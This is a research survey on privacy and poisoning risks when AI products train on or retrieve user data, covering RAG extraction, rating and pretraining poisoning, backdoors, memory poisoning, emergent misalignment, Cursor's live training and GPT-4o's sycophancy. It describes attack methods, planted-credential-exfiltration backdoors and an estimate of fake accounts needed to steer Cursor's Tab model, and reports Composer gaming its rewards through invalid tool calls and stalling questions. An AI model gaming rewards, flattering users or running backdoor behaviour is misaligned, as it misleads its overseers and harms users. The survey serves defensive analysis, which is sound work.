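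An attacker who gets an answer must still work out which parts came from the store, because the model mixes retrieved text with what it learned in training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, compare the answer with an ordinary model's answer to the same question. General medical advice appears in both, while a particular patient's symptoms appear only in the retrieval system's answer. Their classifier uses such differences to pick out the private sentences. They report over 90% extraction accuracy when the attacker knows the store's subject, and 80% when the store mixes several subjects. Since the method sorts sentences within answers, these figures don't measure the share of a store that an attacker can copy.

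These attackers know less than the one who recovered phone numbers from fine-tuned models, who had the exact text of each email up to the number. They get whole documents back without knowing any of the stored text in advance. None of them could add documents to the store, but an attacker who could would also be able to poison it.

All of these extraction experiments used a single store that anyone could search. A permission filter would prevent that, but a shop might still build such a store on purpose, for example so that its assistant can answer Marcus's complaint by looking at how staff resolved similar ones. The useful tickets belong to other customers, including Dana, so a strict filter would remove the feature along with the risk. The shop would then have to write anonymous summaries of past cases or do without the feature.

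### How retrieval affects recall of training data

Retrieval also makes a model less likely to repeat what it learned in training, which matters for an application that both trains on data and retrieves it. Zeng and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model whose training data included the Enron emails. They sent it 5,000 prompts such as "My phone number is", put different kinds of text before them, and counted the real details in the answers.

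| Text placed before the prompt | Email addresses from training | Phone numbers from training | Phone numbers from the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | No store |
| 50 random tokens | 62 | 17 | No store |
| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Retrieved medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrieved emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 65 |

Putting Wikipedia passages in front of the prompt cut the number of email addresses the model output from 245 to 2. Retrieval protected less when the store itself contained emails (last row). The model then output fewer addresses from its training data, but 82 phone numbers in total, three times as many as with no retrieval. Wikipedia passages also did less to stop an attacker who supplied the first 100 tokens of a real email. Without retrieval, the model continued 213 of 1,000 emails closely enough to count as reconstructions,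 compared with 70 when it had the Wikipedia passages.

Each of these tests used a single question, whereas people talk to chatbots over many turns. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, November 2026) tested ten-turn conversations with three open models of six to twelve billion weights. All three had the Enron emails in their original training data. The attacker opened with the first twelve words of a real email and then sent fixed phrases such as "Please call me at". The system retrieved two Wikipedia passages at each turn, and the researchers had checked that the Wikipedia collection contained none of the Enron addresses or numbers.

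An address or number counted only if it was real and absent from the model's input at that moment. This rule matters because 29 to 53% of the matches in the main experiment were copies of something the attacker had typed. The table gives the average count per conversation. "Cleared" means the model saw only the current message, and "kept" means it saw the whole conversation.

| Model | History | No retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction |
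|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Cleared | 0.51 | 0.13 | 74% |
| GPT-J-6B | Kept | 0.91 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Cleared | 1.68 | 0.29 | 83% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Kept | 1.77 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Pythia-12B | Cleared | 1.87 | 0.33 | 82% |
| Pythia-12B | Kept | 1.57 | 1.16 | 26% |

Retrieval cut leaks by 74 to 83% when the conversation history was cleared, but by only 26 to 38% when it was kept, as it is in most chatbots. With retrieval on, keeping one earlier turn led to as many leaks as keeping all of them, or slightly more. To get the larger reduction, a developer would have to clear the history completely, and the chatbot could then no longer understand a follow-up such as "and when will it arrive?"

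Most of the protection came from having extra text in the input, whatever its subject. Khaderi and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. The random passages produced 91 to 99.5% of the reduction with the history cleared and 47 to 78% with it kept, though the results with the history kept were too noisy to separate the effect of extra text from that of relevant text. A likely explanation is that a Wikipedia passage makes the input look less like an email, while an email header and the model's own earlier replies make it look like one again.

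Some of the matches may be lucky guesses, so Khaderi and colleagues removed every address that the model could have built from words it had just seen or written. With retrieval on, keeping the history still produced 3.6 to 4.4 times as many leaks. However, an attacker would struggle to use the output, because only 18 to 28% of the new addresses and 21 to 40% of the new phone numbers the models produced were real.

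The secrets in these experiments came from the models' original training, not from users' data, and all three models are older base models without the chat training that commercial assistants have. If the shop fine-tuned a model on its tickets and then added retrieval from its help pages, Marcus would probably find Dana's number harder to extract than from the fine-tuned model alone. How much harder is unknown, and the effect is not a substitute for keeping her number out of the training data.

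### Quality of personalised answers

Some companies will reject a safer design if it gives worse answers. Fu and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers only for the fine-tuned model, so their results can't show how the two designs compare. Salemi and Zamani compared them for personalisation and found that retrieval from a user's own documents far outperformed per-user adapters.

Their seven tasks include picking which of two papers a researcher would cite, choosing a tag for a film, and writing an email's subject line in the user's style. They scored the writing tasks with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote. The table shows the best result for each method on four of the tasks.

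| Task and measure | No personalisation | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Tagging a film (accuracy) | 0.359 | 0.360 | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| Writing an email subject (ROUGE-1) | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Writing a paper title (ROUGE-1) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.481 |

On the task of choosing a citation, where guessing is right 50% of the time, the adapters learned almost nothing, while retrieval raised accuracy to 67%. Combining the two methods improved results by an average of 15.98% over no personalisation, about one point more than retrieval alone. To get that extra point, Salemi and Zamani had to train 37,560 adapters, which took up about 18 terabytes. The experiments used more than 10,000 hours of GPU time.

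Adapters may do better for people with a lot of data. In five of the seven tasks, their benefit grew with the number of documents in a user's profile. The benefit of retrieval tended to shrink, probably because the right documents were harder to find in a larger collection. The adapters' biggest gain came on the email task, the only one that used a private dataset. The other tasks may have used text the model had already seen in its original training. The system also answers faster with adapters because it has nothing to search.

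The model, FlanT5-XXL, has 11 billion weights and was limited to 512 tokens of input in these tests. Current models accept far more, which should help retrieval by making room for more of a user's documents. Better training methods could also help adapters, so the gap between retrieval and adapters will have changed.

Salemi and Zamani did not test a shared model trained on all users' data. Such a model might learn things about the whole customer base that a personal adapter or personal store can't provide, such as which replies calm angry customers. Their results show that a company can personalise answers without putting private data into shared weights, but not what it gives up by never training a shared model.

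### What each design exposes

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and identified five kinds of leakage. Four involve data moving through the system, starting with the stored dataset, and the fifth involves users' prompts. The fifth applies equally to a fine-tuned model if the company keeps logs. The table excludes logs and compares what an attacker can get by asking questions.

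| Design | What can leak | Who can get it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval limited to documents the user may read | Those documents | The user, and anyone else who receives the answer | An outsider needs a gap in the filter or a wrong permission |
| Retrieval from one store open to all users | Whole documents, and whether a particular document is there | Anyone who can ask questions | Copying took a few hundred questions for a third to a half of 1,000 documents; membership inference took 30 questions and a copy of the document |
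| Shared model fine-tuned on users' data | Text the model learned to produce, and whether a record was in the training data | Anyone who can query the model, and more easily anyone who sees its probabilities or has its weights | Extraction usually needs the words before the secret; repeated text and full fine-tuning raise the risk |
| Shared fine-tuned model with retrieval added | Training text, though less readily, and any stored documents the user can search | Anyone who can query the model | Keeping the chat history removes much of the protection; researchers measured this only on original training data |
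| Separate adapter for each user | That user's data | Anyone whose session loads the adapter | An outsider needs the system to load the wrong adapter, or a copy of the file |

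## Experiments on changing a model's behaviour through user data

An attacker can also use training data to change how a model behaves for everyone it serves. Researchers have done this to fine-tuned models with a few hundred to a few thousand planted examples. Any user can submit false ratings, but there is weaker evidence that this works. A retrieval store is easier to poison than the weights, but the damage is usually narrower and easier to undo.

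### How a rating can teach a model something new

Suppose a company that makes furniture wax wants the shop's assistant to tell customers that its wax never irritates skin. The company can open a customer account, but that only lets it ask questions and click thumbs up or thumbs down. It can't write the assistant's answers or edit its training data.

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, so the same question can get different answers. If the assistant sometimes calls the wax harmless and sometimes warns about rashes, the company can rate the first answer up and the second down. The wording of a question also affects the answers, so users have some influence over which ones the company can rate.

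The shop might train on these ratings with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a form of preference tuning that needs only a thumbs up or down on a single answer. For an answer y to a question x, KTO compares the model in training with the model it started from:

r(x, y) = log [P(y | x) under the new weights / P(y | x) under the old weights]

Training then lowers this loss:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r(x, y) − z))

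Here f is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the strength, and z measures how far the model's answers to x have drifted overall. After a thumbs up, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes that answer more likely.

The company has rewarded one answer to one question, but the same weights also produce the answers to similar questions. A customer who asks whether the wax is safe for a cot may now be more likely to be told that it is harmless. The calculation does not depend on whether the answer is true, but an attacker can only reward answers that the model sometimes gives.

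### What planted ratings taught a small model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and checked the results on a second model of the same size. In the main experiments they mixed 200 planted ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. They tried to teach the model that an invented animal called a "wag" exists, that false financial news was true, and that code could leave out a security check on web connections.

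| What the ratings rewarded | Chose it in a two-option test, before → after | Gave it in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| The invented animal | 5% → 51–65% | Rarely |
| False financial news | 34% → 81% | Rarely |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The range for the animal comes from two versions of the attack, the stronger of which included the question that the attacker wanted to influence. At the lower figure, the ratings had only moved the model from confidently giving the right answer to guessing, since a model that picked between two options at random would choose the false one half the time.

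The attack mostly failed to get invented facts and false news into the open answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them planted, the model's answers reverted to what it had learned before. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them planted, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers, but few attackers could supply half of a provider's ratings.

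Insecure code was much easier to teach than the wag. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to shift its preference, whereas learning about the wag required it to replace one belief with another. If they are right, ratings threaten a model's choices among things it already does, such as which product it recommends, more than its knowledge of facts.

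Their control experiment suggests that an ordinary user's limited access weakens the attack. When they wrote the planted examples themselves instead of rating the model's own answers, the model chose the false option in 97% of two-option tests and gave it in 93% of open answers. Preference tuning can therefore teach facts as well as style.

In that control experiment, the model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed, from 63.2% before training to 62.9% after, so a company that checked only such scores would notice nothing.

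The attack was much weaker with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. The model chose the false claim in 11% of two-option tests and gave it in 5% of open answers. KTO reached 51 to 65% on the same data, so it is hard to accept Hillel and colleagues' description of the effects as "comparable".

An experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the gap. Wu and colleagues used DPO to teach two models to speak negatively about AI, with planted pairs making up 10% of the training data. The trained models gave the planted answer a higher probability than its rival in about 99% of the training pairs. But on new prompts about AI, one model expressed the negative view 30% of the time and the other 7%. Wu and colleagues point out that DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't make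 either likely. If the planted answer's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion while its rival's falls below that, the model has learned the preference but will still almost never write the answer.

Hillel and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5 could be led to produce the planted claim in 43% of answers, which gives an attacker examples of it to rate. They did not train GPT-5 on such ratings or attack a commercial service.

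### Whether honest users drown out an attacker

When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 planted ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% when no ratings were planted. The usual reason for treating ratings as low-risk is that many honest users should outweigh one dishonest one. But the planted ratings had a much larger effect than they would if training simply averaged ratings, as a restaurant's star rating does.

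The best evidence on dilution comes from experiments with documents rather than ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training data included planted documents meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was a phrase, and the behaviour was writing gibberish.

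The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, a share about 22 times larger. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an eight-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

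Diluting the planted documents with ordinary ones fails here because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so training on them does little to reverse what the planted documents taught. Hillel and colleagues offer the same explanation for why dilution fails with ratings.

In later work too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed depended on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to make it secretly send a user's credentials to an attacker after a certain date. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Chance also had a large effect, since four runs that differed only in their random seed succeeded on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests.

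Clean data helped hide this backdoor. When planted examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful runs produced models that also misbehaved on ordinary requests, where someone would probably notice.

Adding clean data to the training set can sometimes make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model with eight billion weights to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but training a model on the output of a copy of itself can pass on habits that don't appear in the text. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else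 in German.

They explain this with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is how much of the planted behaviour the model shows when the trigger is present, n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task or with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 planted examples alone give L = 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%.

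If a model is trained only on the planted lists, it can fit them by linking German either to Michael or to lists of numbers, and linking it to the lists takes a smaller change to the model. Including clean lists in the training data rules out that second link. A support desk's data has the same mix of planted and clean examples, because an attacker's messages arrive among thousands of honest ones in the same format.

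The effect has limits. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with unrelated instruction data, the models stopped producing German. Adding more clean data also weakened the behaviour once an average training batch held less than one planted example, so a large enough dataset may dilute an attack. The models were small, and nearly all the tests used adapters.

### How ratings differ from planted documents

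Souly and colleagues' result applies only partly to ratings, because an attacker who rates answers doesn't control their wording as one who plants a document does. The planted behaviour also appeared only after a trigger that honest data never contained, so honest data didn't train the model against it. The wax company's ratings would compete with those of other customers who ask about the wax, some of whom will reward the warning about rashes.

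Nobody has tested that situation properly. Hillel and colleagues took their clean ratings from a general dataset, which probably contained little or nothing about wags or their invented headlines. Their experiments show that unrelated honest ratings don't cancel false ones, but they didn't measure how many honest ratings on the same question it would take. Attackers probably have the best chance with questions that few other people ask.

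Other research on preference data doesn't settle whether the number or the share of planted examples matters. In *PoisonBench* (2024), an earlier test, the logarithm of how often the planted content appeared rose almost linearly with the planted share, between 0.01% and 5%. But the number of planted examples rose with the share, so the test can't separate their effects.

Many providers first train a reward model on ratings rather than training the final model on them directly. In Google's experiment with planted habits, only about a fifth of the signal passed from the reward model into the final model. Providers can also filter ratings before using them.

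One advantage of ratings for an attacker is that they affect the weights late in training. A behaviour planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage, has to survive all the training that follows. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one of two rival names. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, and under 15% remained in models with 709 million or more.

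Backdoors can be more durable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes planting text in 0.1% of a pretraining dataset to make an agent run an attacker's command when a folder path contained a certain company's name. After three stages of clean training, for 93% of test requests, the largest model, with four billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 10.5% with a rarer trigger that the attacker has to insert.

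Their results also show that the "near-constant" claim doesn't hold for every behaviour. In a single-run comparison with the rarer trigger, cutting the planted share from 0.1% to 0.0005% reduced success from 20% to 1.4%. The smaller share was still 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model write gibberish.

### Planting text in a retrieval store

The wax company would need far less material if the shop's assistant looked up customer reviews instead of training on them. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) established this kind of attack. In that study, planting five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million changed the answers to 97% of the targeted questions. The company wouldn't need access to the database either, because, as Mu and colleagues point out, an attacker can post text on a public site and wait for the system to collect it.

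Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack with newer models and tested how easily they could undo it. They used 100 questions from each of two public sets, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. They counted a question as changed if the system gave the attacker's answer only after they planted their passages. Then they removed the planted passages from the model's input and asked again.

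| Question set | Planted passages per question | Answers changed, out of 100 | Changed back after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 79 | 74 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 62 | 60 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 90 | 87 |

Removing the planted passages restored 96% of the changed answers at once, without retraining. The company still has to find those passages and any cached answers based on them.

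Those counts overstate the damage because Dahal and Xiong's software searched for the text of the attacker's answer, so a model that mentioned a false claim only to reject it counted as fooled. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, 60 answers contained that text, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was uncertain about nine others.

In a retrieval store, a planted text only has to outrank the legitimate texts relevant to the same question, so millions of documents about other subjects don't dilute it. This may explain why the evidence on the effect of store size is mixed. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of the 2024 attack in which success fell as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand.

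The search normally retrieves a planted text only for questions close to its subject, but this limit doesn't hold in a small store that the system consults for everything, such as a list of company rules. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one planted rule made up 1.6% of the store, which implies about 60 rules, and the system retrieved it for around 85% of test prompts. If the shop's assistant checks every reply against a page of house rules, whoever can edit that page can affect nearly every customer.

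### Planting false memories

An attacker can also try to plant a false note among those an assistant saves about its user, for example by hiding text in a document that the user asks the assistant to summarise. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) demonstrated this with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The assistants stored invented facts about the user and could use them in later conversations that no longer included the document.

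An attack's success depends heavily on how the assistant decides what to save. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports attacks on two AI agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Planting false facts that fitted the agent's own rules on what to remember succeeded in 8% of attempts on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Planting a false record of how the agent had handled something before succeeded in 32% and 73% of attempts, respectively. Hermes has a broader policy on what to save, and it loads its saved memory at the start of each session without checking it.

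*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of five memory systems, likewise found that planted text reached later tasks in all of them, at very different rates. Mem0 saved the planted text in only 61% of attempts, perhaps because the language model it uses to extract facts from each session dropped some of the attacker's wording.

A false memory normally affects only the user whose assistant saved it, which makes it the narrowest of these attacks. The user can delete it once they notice it, but it may last a long time because few people reread what their assistant has stored. If several users or agents share a memory, its reach is closer to that of an attack on a retrieval store.

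### Changes that nobody intended

Honest ratings can also make a model worse. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users rarely give a thumbs up to a clarifying question but reward the final answer, so a model trained to predict ratings favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, which encouraged the kind of sycophancy that OpenAI had to correct in ChatGPT in 2025. Because of such biases and a failed experiment, the system's developers gave up on training the model directly on these signals and use them only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

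Fine-tuning on harmless records can weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that ordinary instruction data made chat models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than deliberately harmful data did. A likely reason is that ordinary instruction data consists almost entirely of helpful answers. If the shop fine-tunes on thousands of tickets in which staff did what the customer asked, the model is trained on many examples of complying and few or none of refusing.

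Including refusals in the training data may help a model keep refusing harmful questions. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, every dataset contained harmful questions with refusals, and the models kept refusing such questions when the trigger was absent. The researchers didn't run the same training without the refusals, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Training on a narrow dataset can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Clarke and colleagues describe work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names. The model then took on a 19th-century persona in conversations unrelated to birds.

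Training a model on bad data from one narrow area can make its behaviour dangerous in other areas too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, and it gave harmful or hostile answers to all kinds of prompts. A company could cause this by accident if it trained a model on old customer conversations in which staff gave reckless advice.

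One way to prevent this is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to each bad example. The model should then link the behaviour to the instruction and behave normally without it. Clarke and colleagues tried this with examples of a model gaming its tests. When they trained on only those examples, 6.7% of answers given under the instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When they mixed in ordinary examples, so that the bad ones were a fifth of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Without the instruction, the rate stayed about the same as the untrained model's. A similar instruction not used in training still produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, so a user might set off the behaviour by chance.

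Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's unrelated skills. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, training without planted examples raised a model's accuracy on its intended task from 60% to 88% but lowered its score on a separate test of tool use by roughly 6 to 8 points, about as much as the poisoned versions lost.

Mu and colleagues note that retrieval can also make a model's answers less safe in some cases. But the effect lasts only while the retrieved text is in the model's input.

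## What has happened in products that train on their users

Researchers ran most of their attacks on models they had trained themselves. Companies that train on real people's data have also had failures, and five are documented well enough to examine. In Cursor's code editor and in ChatGPT, training on users' reactions changed the weights and made the model behave worse. Scatter Lab's chatbot Iruda and OpenAI's research agents exposed people's data from stored files. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted abuse after Twitter users set out to make it do so, and Microsoft didn't explain how those users succeeded.

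### Cursor Tab: training on what programmers accept

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs on every user action, over 400 million times a day, so the company has a large record of what people accept and reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains on that record.

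Cursor wanted its Tab model to show fewer unwanted suggestions. When the code doesn't reveal what the programmer intends, it is best to suggest nothing. In 2022 an outside programmer found that GitHub Copilot handled this with a separate small model, which scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language, and skipped those scoring below 15%. Cursor instead changed the weights of the Tab model itself.

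In the simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Training to maximize reward therefore teaches the model to make suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

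The training program changes each weight w according to the rule

new w = w + η × reward × (the slope of log P(suggestion | code) with respect to w)

where η sets the size of the step, as in ordinary training. A positive reward makes the suggestion likelier in that context and a negative one makes it less likely. The calculation is only valid for suggestions that came from the current weights, so Cursor has to release each new version, watch how people react and then train again. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and his co-authors described it, whereas most providers release a new model every few months.

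The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

Although this kind of training doesn't teach the model to predict the programmer's own code, a good suggestion often repeats something from the file. If a suggestion contains a password and the programmer accepts it by pressing Tab, the update makes the model slightly more likely to suggest that password in similar contexts. One acceptance among hundreds of millions probably has a tiny effect, though the post describes no test of this.

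### Composer: from a user's reaction to new weights in five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for it:

1. Software in the editor records how people respond to the model's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns them into rewards.
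3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the change.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new weights.

The whole loop takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The company trains on real use because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, and real use avoids the errors of a simulated user.

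Randomised comparisons on Composer 1.5 showed modest gains. The model's edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and his co-authors describe the signal as noisy and say they need large batches of data to see any progress.

Zhang and Mireshghallah found that later training can make older secrets easier to extract, so Cursor would have to test each of these versions for leaks. The post mentions a check for regressions but none for memorised code.

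### How Composer gamed its rewards

Cursor reported two cases in which training taught Composer to collect rewards without doing what users wanted.

The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call, so Composer could avoid a negative reward on a task it was likely to fail by making an invalid call. Suppose that success earned 1 and failure −1. A model with a 30% chance of success would get an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if it attempted the task and 0 if it made an invalid call, so training would favour the invalid call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

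The second problem involved edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward function never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them. Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring, found that the editing rate would fall steeply if left alone, and changed the reward. CharacterFlywheel had the opposite problem, since its users rarely rewarded a clarifying question.

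Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it can take advantage of any flaw in how Cursor collects data and computes rewards. They argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to finish their work and will react badly, so each trick "essentially becomes a bug report". In a simulation, the model would simply get a higher score.

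This argument is reasonable for tricks that annoy people, but Cursor's own examples only partly support it. Its monitoring caught the drop in edits, and Cursor doesn't say who noticed the broken tool calls. Cursor also argues that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", but in both examples the reward didn't do that.

A user who accepts working code without noticing that it lacks a security check gives the same signal as one who accepts good code. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, pointed out that people sometimes accept a suggestion only because editing it would be more work. Training would then favour code that is nearly right but not worth the effort of fixing over correct code.

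### Whether hostile users could steer it

Neither of Cursor's posts on this training mentions hostile users. In the same Hacker News thread, someone asked whether a small group could keep choosing a malicious software library for a niche task until the model began recommending it to others. The question was hypothetical, but Cursor's simplified reward for Tab makes it possible to estimate how many fake users the attack would take.

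Suppose that honest programmers accept a suggestion to use the library with probability q, and that an attacker's accounts make a share a of the requests in that context and always accept. The overall acceptance rate is q(1 − a) + a, and training favours showing the suggestion once this passes 0.25. The attacker therefore needs

a > (0.25 − q) / (1 − q)

| Honest programmers who accept | Share of requests the attacker needs |
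|---|---|
| 5% | 21% |
| 15% | 12% |
| 20% | 6% |

For a task with a million requests a day, 12% is about 120,000 fake requests, which Cursor would probably notice. For a niche task with 500 requests a day, it is about 60.

A real attack would be harder than this. The model must already suggest the library sometimes, or the attacker has no suggestions to accept. Honest users' reactions in similar contexts would also push the weights the other way, and Cursor may limit how much any one account counts. But the niche case matches a finding by Hillel and colleagues in *LLM Hypnosis* that ordinary ratings on other subjects did little to cancel planted ones.

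Cursor's evaluation step might not help either, because code that uses a malicious library would pass a coding benchmark if the library does its job. If Cursor discovered the attack after a week of continuous updates, it would have trained up to about 33 more versions on top of the poisoned one. It could go back to the weights from before the attack and lose a week of improvements, or try to train the model to stop recommending the library.

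Users who don't share their data with Cursor run less risk of having it leak through the model, but they still receive the same weights. According to the copy of Cursor's privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, a user's agreement is one of the conditions under which Cursor may train on their inputs and suggestions. A Hacker News commenter warned that the sharing setting is on by default.

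It is unclear whether Cursor still trains this way. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, concentrates on other methods. Cursor used 25 times more synthetic tasks than for Composer 2 and gave the model written hints where it had gone wrong. The post doesn't mention live training or hostile users, but it does describe new tricks in simulated tasks. In one, Composer had to rebuild a deleted function and recovered its signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these tricks with automated monitoring, so monitoring can catch some of the tricks that the Composer post expects annoyed users to expose.

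SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Cursor (2026) expected the deal to give it more computing power to train stronger models.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to a model's input, and this reduced the problem within hours. The next day it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

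To update ChatGPT, OpenAI starts with a model it has already trained to continue text. It fine-tunes the model on good responses written by people or other models, then uses reinforcement learning, scoring each response with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

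A made-up example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, then

- honest answer: 0.8w + 0.6(1 − w)
- flattering answer: 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w)

The honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.58 at w = 0.8 but loses by 0.68 to 0.74 at w = 0.4. The underlying scores are the same in both cases, and no user has lied about what they liked.

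OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, and the model had just been trained on the same kind of signal, so the trial was a poor check. Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

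The GPT‑4o sycophancy episode is strong evidence that ratings can change a production model's behaviour for people who never rated anything. OpenAI had no reason to invent an embarrassing explanation, and it has the training records. But it published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which sounds simpler than its later explanation.

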